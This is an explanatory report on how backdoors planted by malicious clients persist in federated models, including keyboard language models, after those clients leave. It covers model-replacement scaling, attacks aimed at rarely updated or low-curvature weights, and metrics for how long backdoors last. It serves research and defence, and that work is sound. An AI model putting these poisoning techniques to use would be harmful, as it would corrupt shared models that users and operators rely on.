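# Persistence of backdoors in federated models after a malicious participant leaves

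## What stays in a shared model when a malicious participant leaves?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many participants keep to themselves. A central server holds the model. The participants, or clients, train copies of it on their own phones or computers and send back only the changes to its weights, the numbers that determine what the model computes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They designed it for data such as photographs and typed text, which phone owners may not want to send to a data centre. Google uses it to train next-word prediction for its Android keyboard, Gboard, and Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, also name Apple's voice assistant Siri and its QuickType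 keyboard. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, report that other groups train on medical records from several hospitals or financial data from several banks.

In the usual design the server never sees the training data, so it cannot directly check that a client trained honestly. A malicious client can therefore give the shared model a backdoor, a learned behaviour that produces the attacker's chosen output on inputs with a certain feature and leaves other outputs unchanged. The backdoor remains after that client leaves, even if all the remaining clients are honest and train only on their own unaltered data. It lasts until later training happens to overwrite the weights that produce it, which has taken from about a dozen rounds to many hundreds in published experiments.

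### One round of training

In each round, the server picks some clients at random and sends them the current model. Each client trains its copy on local data and returns the result. The server combines the results into a new shared model, which is the starting point for the next round. A client's update is the difference between the model it returns and the model it received, and some systems transmit only the update.

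The most common combining rule is FedAvg, short for federated averaging. Write $w_t$ for the shared weights at the start of round $t$, $S_t$ for the set of clients in that round, $w_{t+1}^k$ for the weights that client $k$ returns, and $n_k$ for the number of training examples it holds. Then

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k .$$

In terms of updates, with $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, the same rule reads

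$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k .$$

When clients are weighted by dataset size, a client with 200 examples counts twice as much as one with 100. Security researchers often drop this weighting and give each of the $K$ clients in a round an equal share, $1/K$. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *BackFed*, a benchmark for attacks and defences, that a malicious client could otherwise gain influence by claiming a larger dataset than it has.

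Clients' data differ a good deal (they are non-IID, or not independent and identically distributed). One person's typing, for example, does not resemble that of the whole population. Honest updates therefore point in many directions, so an unusual update is weak evidence of an attack. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) argue in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that the server should by design accept even inaccurate local models that differ greatly from the shared one, because the purpose of federated learning is to learn from diverse clients. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the combined total of the updates, so it cannot inspect them individually.

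### A backdoor and the two figures that describe it

A backdoor in a model that classifies handwritten digits could make it label any image with a small white square in the corner as "7", while its handling of all other images stays the same. The white square is the trigger, the input feature that activates the backdoor.

Two percentages describe such a model. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images, without the square, that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of images with the square that receive the attacker's chosen label. In symbols, for a model $f$, an ordinary test set $D$ of images $x$ with correct labels $y$, a set $D^*$ of triggered images and a target label $\tau$:

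$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in D : f(x)=y\}|}{|D|}, \qquad \text{ASR} = \frac{|\{x\in D^* : f(x)=\tau\}|}{|D^*|}.$$

The two sets have no images in common, so a model can score high on both. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, ran almost exactly this example on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their poisoned model had a clean accuracy of 97.8% and an ASR of 99.8%. A second model, trained from scratch with only the honest clients, had the same clean accuracy but an ASR of 0.3%.

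The white square is an artificial trigger, because somebody has to add it to the image. Lachnit and Karame contrast it with semantic triggers, which are ordinary properties of the input. For example, Bagdasaryan and colleagues made an image classifier label cars with a racing stripe as birds. A user with no connection to the attacker can unknowingly set off this backdoor by photographing a car with a racing stripe.

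### What the malicious client trains for

*FAROS* (2026), a paper on defences, sets two conditions for a successful backdoor: the model must give the target label on triggered inputs, and its performance on clean inputs must be indistinguishable from that of an honest model. A malicious client can pursue both at once by minimising a weighted sum of two losses, where a loss is a number that grows as the model's answers get worse:

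$$L(w) = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{main}}(w) + \lambda\,L_{\text{backdoor}}(w), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1 .$$

$L_{\text{main}}$ is the ordinary loss, which measures errors on normal digits with their correct labels. Any change that makes the model worse at reading normal digits raises this loss, so it acts as a restraint. $L_{\text{backdoor}}$ measures errors on triggered digits, counting the attacker's label as correct. It falls only as the model outputs "7" for more images that contain the square.

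The client is honest when $\lambda = 0$, but when $\lambda = 1$ nothing ties the behaviour to the square, and the easiest solution is a model that answers "7" to everything. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw a version of this with a pixel-pattern trigger, where their model labelled most images as birds unless they included much more ordinary data. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) writes the objective as a plain sum with no $\lambda$, so the balance depends on how many examples of each kind the client trains on.

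The restraining term still matters after the malicious client leaves. Honest clients minimise only the ordinary loss, so if the poisoned model already does well on that loss, nothing in their training directly corrects the backdoor.

### How averaging dilutes an update, and how scaling restores it

Averaging does put an obstacle in the attacker's way. Consider a single weight whose shared value is 0.50, and ten clients with equal shares. Nine are honest, and to keep the sum simple let their updates cancel out on this weight. The malicious client's training has moved its own copy to 0.70, an update of +0.20. The server computes

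$$0.50 + \frac{0.20}{10} = 0.52 .$$

One tenth of the intended change reaches the shared model. This dilution can keep a backdoor out entirely. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues let one client poison its data and submit an ordinary update in one round, the backdoor did not appear.

But the client decides what it sends. If it reports an update of +2.00 in place of +0.20, the average becomes

$$0.50 + \frac{2.00}{10} = 0.70 ,$$

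which is the value the attacker wanted. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call the same operation on all the weights at once *model replacement*. Let $X$ be the model the attacker wants everyone to have and $m$ the number of clients in the round. If the malicious client submits $m(X - w_t)$ as its update, then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{m}\Big[m(X-w_t) + \sum_{\text{honest}} \Delta_k\Big] = X + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{honest}} \Delta_k .$$

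The old shared model drops out of the equation, leaving the attacker's model plus the honest clients' updates from that round. Near convergence, those updates mostly reflect quirks of individual datasets and largely cancel out, so their combined contribution is small. The method therefore works best late in training.

In the 2018 experiments, one malicious client participating in a single round immediately raised accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100% without affecting accuracy on the main task. The backdoor then faded gradually over the following rounds. The server had no defence against oversized updates. A server that can measure updates can apply norm clipping, which shrinks any update whose overall size exceeds a limit and so removes most of the benefit an attacker gains by scaling up an update.

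Clipping slows an attack but may not stop it. In the toy example, suppose the malicious client takes part in every round without scaling its update, and the honest updates keep cancelling each other out. Each round then moves the weight a tenth of the remaining distance to 0.70. It goes from 0.50 to 0.52 to 0.538, and after 22 rounds it has covered about nine-tenths of the original distance. Real training is messier, but repeated participation has the same general effect. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) used norm clipping in all its experiments, and the baseline attack still reached 100% on every trigger after the attacker had taken part in 40 rounds.

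### Why removing the client leaves the change in place

A backdoor that enters the model in this way is a functional rewrite, meaning a change in what the model computes that is held in its weights rather than in a separable component. Some older attacks on finished models inserted a distinct malicious component, which a defender might find and remove. In the federated case, the weight that is now 0.70 also helps the model read ordinary digits, and a defender can't tell from that value that 0.20 of it came from the attacker.

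In *FedUP*, Romandini, Borcea and colleagues (2025) tried to clean a poisoned model by setting selected weights to zero, but honest and malicious clients had changed overlapping sets of weights. Selecting the malicious clients' largest weights gave poor results, so they had to select large weights on which honest and malicious updates disagreed most.

In the next round, the server follows its normal procedure and sends the altered weights to a new selection of clients, who all start training from 0.70. If training on their data lowers the weight slightly, the average may fall to 0.69. Nothing in the procedure pulls it back towards 0.50, because that value is no longer used in the calculation. Honest clients correct the weight only to the extent that it increases the error on their own examples.

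Deleting a malicious account stops new poisoned updates but does not remove anything the model has already learned. Zhao and colleagues write that after detection and removal of the malicious clients, "the model remains affected". Romandini and colleagues also call detection insufficient, and treat removing the malicious clients' contribution as a separate, still open problem.

The server may not have the malicious updates it would need to undo the damage. McMahan and colleagues saw no reason to store updates once the server had applied them, which is sensible for privacy. Even if the server kept the malicious updates and subtracted them from the final model, the result would generally differ from the model that honest training would have produced, because honest clients computed their later updates from the altered weights. Zhao and colleagues criticise this sort of numerical rollback for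 often leaving malicious influence behind.

Further honest training can still weaken the backdoor. Lachnit and Karame attribute this fading to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose one learned task while they train on another. The amount of fading varies, and in simulations of surveillance systems, *STAIN-FL* (2026) found that honest aggregation alone did not remove embedded backdoors. The residual effect is the part of the attacker's influence that remains in the model at a given moment, and its persistence is how long and how strongly it lasts. Many authors call this "durability", and some summarize it as a lifespan, the number of rounds for which the attack success rate (ASR) stays above a chosen threshold.

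### Four meanings of "leaving"

The phrase "after the attacker leaves" covers several situations, which differ in whether the attacker can come back and in what the server knows.

In most experiments, a malicious participant leaves when the attack window ends. Researchers set a period in which malicious clients may take part, then continue training with only honest clients. Dao and colleagues, for example, use a window of 300 rounds followed by 300 post-attack rounds. The experimenter can guarantee that no malicious clients remain after the window, but no real operator can.

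In a deployed system, a client may not be selected again, or not for a long time. Daly and colleagues report that in the older version of Gboard's training system, each round used about 6,500 devices, and a device had to wait six days between contributions. Over 5,000 rounds of training an English model, one device could take part at most 8 times, with at least 561 rounds between appearances. For a Japanese model, 8.5 million devices contributed over 3,000 rounds, an average of 2.3 contributions each. An attacker with one phone is therefore absent from nearly every round, even if no one has detected or removed it. The absence may be temporary, however, and an attacker with many phones may have another one taking part in the rounds between.

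An operator can also expel a client it has identified as malicious. The operator then knows whose contribution to remove, which makes a targeted repair possible. Zhang and colleagues mention a blunter variant in which the operator continues training on trusted devices only. This excludes malicious clients whether or not anyone has identified them.

Finally, a client may leave voluntarily. Owners of Gboard devices can opt out of training, but this affects only future contributions. Making the model forget past data requires a different procedure, federated unlearning, which *FedMUA* (2025) describes as a way for the server to erase a client's data on request. Romandini and colleagues point out that many unlearning methods assume the departing client is trustworthy and will help, but an attacker has no reason to help. *FedMUA* also shows that a malicious client can use an unlearning request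 as an attack.

In all four cases, the weights on the server stay the same when the participant leaves, unless somebody takes a further step.

### Why persistence matters in a system that keeps training

A backdoor present when training ends stays in the model, but federated training often continues. Bagdasaryan and colleagues stress that clients keep updating such models throughout deployment, which gives a malicious client repeated chances to be selected and honest clients repeated chances to overwrite its changes.

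Whether a backdoor reaches users then depends on when it enters the model. According to *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), Google typically tests and deploys a keyboard model after several thousand rounds. A backdoor that enters early has to last through most of those rounds to reach users, and Zhang and colleagues note that many would not. One that enters shortly before the release has to last only briefly. The released copy on users' phones then keeps whatever the model contained until the next release replaces it.

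The English model that Daly and colleagues describe went through 8,616 rounds in 85 days, about a hundred a day. At that pace, a backdoor that lasts 300 rounds after the attack stays in the shared model for roughly three days, and one that lasts 3,000 rounds stays for about a month. This conversion is rough because research simulations use far fewer clients per round than Gboard does, and a backdoor may not last equally long in both.

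In the newer Google system that Daly and colleagues now run in production, phones upload encrypted training data once, and servers with protected hardware do the training. Phones no longer compute updates, so a malicious phone can't scale one, although it could presumably still upload poisoned examples. In one English model, each upload could enter training up to three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart, so a phone that disconnected right after uploading could still influence the model thousands of rounds later.

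## How is the remaining effect measured in later rounds?

To measure persistence, researchers simulate an attack window followed by hundreds or thousands of honest-only rounds. After each round, they record the shared model's clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). Most measures of persistence reduce the curve of post-attack ASR to a single number. Measuring ASR requires knowing the trigger, so the operator of a real system normally can't do it.

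This design leaves several choices open, including how often malicious clients participate. Dao and colleagues found three patterns in earlier work: malicious clients submit scaled updates in a single round, one appears at fixed intervals, or all of them take part in every round of the window. In most of their own experiments, the server picks malicious clients at random, as a real server would. With random selection, the length of the window is a poor guide to the amount of poisoning. In *Watch Out for the Lifespan*, Vuillod, Moëllic and Dutertre (2025) made 5 of 100 clients malicious and had the server pick 10 per round. At those odds, about 58% of the rounds in the window include no malicious client.

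The measured ASR also depends on the test inputs. Dao and colleagues report that the *Neurotoxin* experiments used the same data for poisoned training and testing, so their ASR may partly reflect memorization of particular examples.

### An invented curve

Suppose that the ASR, in per cent, follows

$$\text{ASR}(t) = 10 + 85 \times 0.98^{t},$$

where $t$ is the number of post-attack rounds and $t=0$ is the model at the end of the attack window. The curve starts at 95%. The part above 10% shrinks by 2% each round, which halves it about every 34 rounds. The ASR is 48% after 40 rounds, 27% after 80 and 18% after 120. It approaches 10% but never falls below it. Real curves are more jagged and need not have this shape, but a smooth one makes the measures easier to compare.

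### Lifespan

Zhang and colleagues proposed lifespan as a way to compare attacks. They number the rounds from the first one without the attacker (they call rounds "epochs") and choose a threshold $\kappa$, normally 50%. In this report's notation, their formula is

$$l = \max\{\, t : \text{ASR}(t) > \kappa \,\},$$

the last round in which the ASR is above the threshold. For the invented curve, the condition $85 \times 0.98^{t} > 40$ holds as long as

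$$t < \frac{\ln(40/85)}{\ln 0.98} \approx 37.3 ,$$

so the lifespan is 37 rounds. Other thresholds give very different answers for the same backdoor:

| Threshold | Lifespan of the invented curve |
|---|---|
| 60% | 26 rounds |
| 50% | 37 rounds |
| 40% | 51 rounds |
| 25% | 85 rounds |
| 20% | 105 rounds |
| 10% | no end |

Dai and Li (2023), in *Chameleon*, make the threshold part of the measure's name. Their $\gamma$-lifespan is

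$$L(\gamma) = \max\{\, t : \text{ASR}(t) > \gamma \,\} - t_0 ,$$

where $t$ now counts rounds from the start of training and $t_0$ is the round in which the attacker finishes poisoning. This is Zhang and colleagues' measure with the subtraction written out. One of Dai and Li's backdoors had a 50% lifespan of 1,106 rounds and a 40% lifespan of 1,120. Lowering the threshold by the same amount on the invented curve also adds 14 rounds, but there the increase is more than a third. Without the curve, nobody can convert a lifespan at one threshold into a lifespan at another.

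Vuillod and colleagues again define an x%-lifespan as the last round with an ASR above x%, and they also define a convergence time, the first round in which the ASR exceeds x%. Their formula doesn't subtract the attack window, and it is unclear from their results where the count begins. In runs of 1,500 rounds with malicious clients present for the first 200, they report one 60% lifespan as more than 1,500 rounds. That fits a count from the start of training, since there are only 1,300 post-attack rounds. But they also report a lifespan of 90 rounds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with the same 200-round window. If the count began at the start of training, that backdoor would have faded for good during the attack. A lifespan of 330 rounds in the same table could therefore mean 330 post-attack rounds or only 130.

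Some papers use the words more loosely. *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning* (2023), a survey, defines lifespan as how long the backdoor effect remains in the model, with no threshold. If any ASR above zero counts as an effect, the invented curve has an infinite lifespan. *SDBA* (Choe, Park and colleagues, 2024) includes success during the attack in durability, so a backdoor should keep entering the model despite any defences and then last after the injection ends.

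Lifespan also depends on how thoroughly the attacker has planted the backdoor, and the ASR at the end of the window is only a crude measure of this. Vuillod and colleagues ran one attack with windows of 40, 70 and 100 rounds and reached final ASRs of 93.5%, 99.1% and 99.8%. The 60% lifespan was more than three times as long after the longest window as after the shortest. If the invented curve started at 99.8% instead of 93.5% and decayed at the same rate, its 60% lifespan would grow only from 25 rounds to 28. Presumably the extra poisoned rounds keep strengthening the backdoor even after the ASR is close to 100%. Vuillod and colleagues argue for longer windows, so that experiments measure the worst case and don't mistake fast injection for persistence.

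### Fixed readings, round counts and volatility

Another approach is to measure the ASR at fixed rounds. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced "attack persistence", quantified as ASR-t, the ASR $t$ rounds after the attack is complete, and reported it at 0, 40, 80 and 120 rounds. On GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign images, the paper's own attack started at 82.6% and fell to 58.4% after 40 rounds, but only to 57.8% after 120. An older attack started at 99.7% and fell to 31.3% after 40 rounds and 1.0% after 120. With a 60% threshold, the newer attack would seem to end within 40 rounds, but with a 50% threshold it would still count as active at the last reading.

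ASR-t can also distinguish between attacks whose lifespans both exceed the measurement period. On CIFAR-10, the two attacks still had ASRs of 79.5% and 70.7% after 120 rounds, so neither had fallen below the 50% threshold that marks the end of a lifespan. But ASR-t is measured at only four chosen rounds, so it doesn't show what happens after the last one.

*STAIN-FL*, the study of surveillance systems, uses three measures, including threshold-based durability and impact rounds. Threshold-based durability is the number of post-attack rounds the ASR takes to "fall and remain below" a threshold, with thresholds from 50% down to 20%. Impact rounds are the post-attack rounds with an ASR at or above the threshold, whether or not they are consecutive. These measures agree with lifespan to within about a round on the smooth invented curve, but they can differ widely on a jagged one.

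The remaining measure in *STAIN-FL* is based on volatility. It takes the standard deviation of the ASR over a moving window of ten rounds and records how long this takes to fall below 10, 5 or 3 percentage points. This shows when the ASR stabilises, whatever its level. The invented curve meets the 5-point limit in its first ten rounds and the 3-point limit after about 30, when the ASR is still around 55%. *STAIN-FL* stresses that a backdoor can be stable and still active, so low volatility is not evidence of removal.

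### When the curve hovers at the threshold

Suppose the ASR in six consecutive rounds is 53, 48, 52, 47, 51 and 46%, and the threshold is 50%. The ASR first drops below the threshold in the second round, is last above it in the fifth, and is above it in three rounds in total. Any of these three numbers could be called the lifespan. Zhang and colleagues define lifespan in words as the first round in which the ASR drops below the threshold, but their formula gives the last round above it.

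Noise distorts the measured lifespan most where the curve is nearly flat. In *STAIN-FL*, the ASR under FedAvg had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points after the attack. An upward swing of that size could lift the invented curve above 50% as late as round 45, eight rounds later than without noise. At a 20% threshold, the same swing could extend the lifespan from 105 rounds to 151.

*STAIN-FL* also shows that two ways of counting rounds can give very different results. For its intermittent attacks under FedAvg, the ASR took an average of 120 rounds to fall and remain below 25%, but it was at or above 25% in an average of 336 post-attack rounds. Taken literally, these figures are incompatible, because an ASR that stays below 25% after round 120 can't be at or above 25% for 336 rounds. *STAIN-FL* probably judged "remain below" over a limited stretch of rounds or on a smoothed curve,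 with individual readings later rising above 25% again. Its abstract gives the larger figure and describes the backdoor as remaining above the threshold for that long, which a reader could easily take to mean 336 consecutive rounds.

A paper should state its counting rule and report the first round in which the attack success rate (ASR) drops below the threshold, the last round in which it is above the threshold, and the total number of rounds above it. If the rule requires the ASR to stay below the threshold, the paper should also specify for how many rounds. Repeating the run with different random choices of clients shows how much of the difference between two attacks is noise.

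### When the run ends before the backdoor does

A simulation may end while the backdoor still works. If a run of the invented example stops after 30 rounds, the ASR is still 56%, so the 50% lifespan is unknown. The formula nevertheless returns 30, because that is the last round in the data. Statisticians call such an observation censored, meaning that the true duration is at least as long as the recorded one.

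The lifespans of the most persistent backdoors are often censored, meaning that the experiment ends before they can be measured in full. In *Infighting in the Dark* (2024), the attack window covered the first 100 rounds, and training continued for 900 more. Two attacks still had ASRs above 90% at the end, which the paper correctly reports as lifespans of over 900 rounds. Zhang and colleagues could not give a lifespan for one backdoor in a digit classifier because it stayed above the threshold for thousands of rounds. *STAIN-FL* reports "NA" where the ASR never settled below the threshold before the run ended.

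If a run ends before the backdoor fades, the lifespan is censored and should be reported as greater than the length of the run, along with the final ASR. Leaving censored lifespans out of an average makes the attack look less persistent, because they are the longest ones. Recording the length of the run as the lifespan has the same effect. Researchers can instead extend the run, compare all attacks at a round that every run reached, or use survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for data in which some durations are censored.

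### When a mean hides the decay

Averaging the invented curve over the 300 rounds after the attack gives an ASR of about 24%. A second backdoor that stayed at 24% throughout would have the same mean, even though the invented one has dropped to just over 10% by round 300.

The mean also depends on when measurement stops. Over the first 100 rounds after the attack it is 46%, and anyone who runs the same experiment for longer will report a weaker backdoor. Including the attack window raises the mean. If the ASR was 95% throughout a 300-round attack window, the mean over all 600 rounds is about 59%, even though the hypothetical backdoor's ASR falls below that level within 30 rounds after the attack ends.

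Averages across experiments can also hide wide variation. *STAIN-FL* reports a mean of 120 rounds over five versions of the attack, with individual results ranging from 55 to 250 rounds.

Publishing the full curve of attack success rate (ASR) over rounds for each setting avoids this problem. If space is short, reporting the ASR at the end of the attack, at several fixed later rounds and at the end of the run preserves most of the information. Any post-attack average should exclude the attack window.

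### When the trigger works on a model that nobody attacked

Some triggered inputs would receive the attacker's chosen output without any attack. They count towards the ASR, but they are not a residual effect.

A model without a backdoor can still have an ASR above zero if some test images already belong to the target class. If the target label is "7" and a tenth of the triggered test images are sevens, a model that classifies every image correctly has an ASR of 10%. Liu and colleagues avoid this by leaving target-class images out of the test. The minimum is higher for tasks with only two possible answers. Zhang and colleagues put it at a likely 50% for their two tasks of classifying texts as positive or negative. They say they raised the lifespan threshold to 75% for these tasks, but their tables use 60%.

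Natural triggers also make it hard to separate the backdoor's effect from ordinary errors. *STAIN-FL* uses poor lighting as a trigger, and its backdoor makes the model label crimes in dark videos as normal. A model without the backdoor would presumably also miss some crimes in the dark. The paper's thresholds apply to the total share of missed crimes, which includes both kinds of error.

The ASR needs the most careful interpretation when the attacker optimises the trigger against the model. A3FL, an attack from 2023, keeps adjusting the pattern of its patch by gradient descent. Such a patch might fool even a model with no backdoor. A3FL was one of the two attacks with an ASR above 90% at the end of the run in *Infighting in the Dark*, but the ASR alone cannot show how much of that success came from altered weights and how much from the patch.

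The control is a twin model, trained for the same number of rounds on the same honest clients' data but without the attack. Testing both models on the same triggered inputs gives the excess

$$E(t) = \text{ASR}_{\text{attacked}}(t) - \text{ASR}_{\text{twin}}(t).$$

Zhao and colleagues trained an honest-only digit model, and its attack success rate (ASR) of 0.3% provides this baseline for their white-square trigger. Vuillod and colleagues also include a run with no attack and report that its ASR never reached 95%. This rules out near-perfect success without an attack, but the baseline could still be 40% or even 80%. For an optimised trigger, the honest-only model has to be tested on the final version of the patch, because its result on a plain coloured square would not carry over.

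The interpretation of the invented curve depends on the twin's ASR. If the twin's ASR is also 10%, the excess is $85 \times 0.98^{t}$ and the backdoor is fading towards zero. If the twin's ASR is zero, the attacker caused the last 10 percentage points, and further honest training at the same pace will never remove them.

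## Why does honest training erase some backdoors and leave others?

Honest training erases a backdoor only as a side effect of adjusting the weights the backdoor depends on. The backdoor fades quickly if honest training keeps adjusting those weights, but it can last for thousands of rounds if they hardly change.

Two older papers developed this idea. *FL-WBC* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) derived a formula for how an attack's effect on the weights changes from one honest round to the next. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced an attack that uses rarely updated weights, and its measurements test the same idea. Both papers used mostly small models.

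### A single planted weight

Zhang and colleagues begin with a toy case in which the attacker needs to change only one weight. The attacker raises it and then leaves. If the weight matters for the ordinary task, there is some chance in each later round that honest clients will push it back down, so the planted value is less and less likely to survive as the rounds pass. Honest clients have no reason to move a weight that does not matter for that task.

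Suppose a backdoor depends on one weight, and each honest round has a 5% chance of overwriting it. The backdoor then survives $t$ rounds with probability $0.95^t$, which is about 50% after 13 rounds and 0.6% after 100. If the chance per round is only 0.5%, the survival probability doesn't fall to 50% until about round 138. A weight that honest clients overwrite a tenth as often keeps its planted value about ten times as long.

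In this toy case, a weight is either intact or overwritten. Real updates usually change a weight slightly, and a real backdoor involves many weights, some of which honest training adjusts more than others. The formula in *FL-WBC* allows for both small changes and differences between weights.

### How the attacker's change carries over from round to round

The comparison with an honestly trained twin, which the previous section used for the attack success rate (ASR), also works for the weights themselves. Write $w_t$ for the attacked model's weights, $\tilde w_t$ for the twin's, and

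$$\delta_t = w_t - \tilde w_t$$

for the difference, which Sun and colleagues call the attack effect on parameters. (They subtract in the other order, which only flips the sign.)

Once the attacker has left, the same honest clients train both models on the same examples, so the models differ only in where each round starts. Take one training step by one client. Let $F$ be the client's loss, $\nabla F$ its gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The twin moves from $\tilde w$ to $\tilde w - \eta\nabla F(\tilde w)$, and the attacked model moves from $\tilde w+\delta$ to $\tilde w+\delta-\eta\nabla F(\tilde w+\delta)$. Subtracting one from the other gives the new difference:

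$$\delta_{\text{new}} = \delta - \eta\big[\nabla F(\tilde w+\delta)-\nabla F(\tilde w)\big].$$

The difference changes only if the two models receive different gradients. For a small $\delta$, the gap between the gradients is approximately $H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the honest loss. The Hessian describes curvature, or how sharply the gradient changes as the weights move in a given direction. So

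$$\delta_{\text{new}} \approx (I-\eta H)\,\delta ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves $\delta$ as it is. A client that takes $J$ steps applies $J$ such factors. The server then averages over the $K$ clients in the round, here with equal shares:

$$\delta_t \approx \left[\frac1K\sum_{k\in S_t}\ \prod_{i=1}^{J}\big(I-\eta H^{k}_{t,i}\big)\right]\delta_{t-1}.$$

If every client's Hessian maps $\delta$ to zero, each factor leaves $\delta$ unchanged, and the whole effect passes to the next round. A matrix's kernel is the set of directions it maps to zero. Sun and colleagues conclude that attacks persist because their effects lie in the kernels of the honest clients' Hessians.

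The formula does not include the attacker's goal, so it is expected to apply to backdoors as well as to the attack tested. The server's combining rule helps little after the attack. A rule such as the median limits outlying updates, but every update is now honest, so there is nothing to limit. The server can't calculate $H$ either, because that requires the clients' data. In experiments with one mislabelled image, neither the median nor a trimmed mean (which discards the highest and lowest values for each weight) removed the effect within ten rounds.

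### Curvature and the rate of decay

For a single weight, the Hessian is a number $h$, and a round with $J$ local steps multiplies the difference by $(1-\eta h)^J$. In a simple model of the white-square trigger from the first section, one weight reads a corner pixel, which has the value $x=1$ if it is bright and $x=0$ if it is dark. If the loss is half the squared error, $h$ is the average of $x^2$ over the honest images, which is the share of those images where the pixel is bright.

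With a learning rate of 0.01 and ten local steps per round, the difference decays as follows:

| Curvature $h$ | Left after 1 round | Rounds until half is left | Left after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.4% | 7 | 0.004% |
| 0.1 | 99.0% | 69 | 36.8% |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 693 | 90.5% |
| 0 | 100% | never | 100% |

If the corner is bright in every honest image, the attacker's change to the weight halves in about 7 rounds. In the earlier example, the increase from 0.50 to 0.70 would shrink from 0.20 to 0.10 in that time. If the corner is bright in one image in a hundred, halving takes 693 rounds. If it is always dark, the weight affects the output only when the white square is present, so its gradient in honest training is always zero and the planted value stays permanently.

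A backdoor spread across many weights combines these cases. Honest training soon removes the part of $\delta$ in high-curvature directions and removes the rest slowly, so $\delta$ can shrink fast at first and then hardly at all. The ASR need not follow the same curve. A classifier outputs the label with the highest score, so the attacker's label may keep scoring highest while $\delta$ shrinks, then drop below another label within a few rounds.

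Curvature can also be negative, where the loss bends downwards. The factor is then greater than one, so honest training widens the gap between the two models.

The formula depends on the learning rate $\eta$ and the curvature $h$ only through their product, so doubling either has the same effect. This fits Lachnit and Karame's finding that a higher learning rate for honest clients weakens backdoors. One of their explanations is that honest updates then have a greater effect on the shared model. The other, which the formula does not cover, is that high learning rates act as a regularizer, discouraging the model from fitting peculiarities of its training data. Some servers also multiply the averaged update by their own learning rate, and Dao and colleagues found that this rate varies between studies.

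Curvatures in neural networks span a far wider range than those in the table. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports every Hessian eigenvalue (the curvature along each of the matrix's natural directions) for a recurrent network with 4,611 weights, small enough to compute them all. About 23 directions carried almost all the curvature. The other eigenvalues decreased smoothly over nine orders of magnitude, with no gap between curved directions and flat ones. The largest eigenvalue was typically about 10.8. With the learning rate and local steps used above, a difference in that direction would halve in less than one round, while a difference in a direction with a billionth of that curvature would take more than 600 million rounds to halve. No experiment could distinguish such slow decay from none, so the number of directions counted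 as "undecaying" depends on how long the experiment runs.

### What Sun and colleagues measured

Sun and colleagues checked their explanation on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They divided the data evenly among 100 clients, 5 of them malicious. All 5 malicious clients took part in ten attack rounds scattered over the first hundred rounds of training. Only honest clients took part in the other rounds.

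To find $\delta$ for each attack round, the researchers had the malicious clients train twice, once honestly and once maliciously, and compared the resulting shared models. They multiplied $\delta$ by the honest clients' Hessians from the following round and averaged the products. After the first attack, in round 5, the result was 3.56, and the attack's effect faded rapidly. After the other nine attacks, the result was between 0.00 and 0.07, and the wrong labels persisted until the next attack.

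This matches the formula, but nine of the ten attacks are nearly alike, so the contrast depends on a single round. That round came very early in training, when the model changes so much in each round that an attack might fade for other reasons. The calculation also does not factor out the size of $\delta$. If one attack's effect is still in the model when the next attack comes, the malicious clients have little left to change, so their $\delta$ is small and so is its product with any Hessian.

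A second experiment is more convincing because it changes the product within the same rounds. Sun and colleagues gave the malicious clients an extra objective that pushed $\delta$ towards the kernel. The product fell from 3.56 to 1.06 in round 5, from 0.05 to 0.00 in round 60, and from 0.07 to 0.00 in round 67. In all three cases, the attack's effect lasted longer than it did without the extra objective.

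The results have limits as evidence about backdoors. In attack rounds, 5 of the 10 participating clients were malicious, a far larger share than most backdoor studies assume. The attack also used no trigger but taught the model wrong labels for particular images, so the experiment does not show whether a rule that applies to every image with a white square would behave the same way. Finally, the formula is a linear approximation that holds for small differences, but an attacker who scales up an update can move the model a long way in one round.

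A backdoor may stop working even if $\delta$ does not change, because both models continue to learn and the attacker's change may not produce the intended output once the weights around it have moved. Sun and colleagues assume that $\delta$ dominates the outcome, on the grounds that the misclassification in their experiments outlasted many honest updates.

### When clients hold different kinds of data

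Sun and colleagues also found that the attack lasted longer when the data were non-IID. In one set of tests, malicious clients taught the model wrong labels for ten images, and the researchers counted the rounds until the model's error on those images fell below its ordinary error rate. With the median as the combining rule, this took 5 rounds on evenly mixed Fashion-MNIST data and 7 on non-IID data. On CIFAR-10, it took 6 and 8 rounds. Across eight such comparisons with different combining rules, it always took longer on non-IID data, usually by one or two rounds.

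They attribute the delay to the clients' Hessians. A client with only a few classes of images trains only part of the model, so more entries in its Hessian are zero and the kernel is likely to be larger. Even with evenly mixed data, more than 60% of the entries were zero in most training steps. This explanation fits an earlier result in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017), where the number of large Hessian eigenvalues in a small classifier exactly matched the number of classes in its data. By that count, a client with two classes would have about two steep directions, compared with ten for a client with ten classes.

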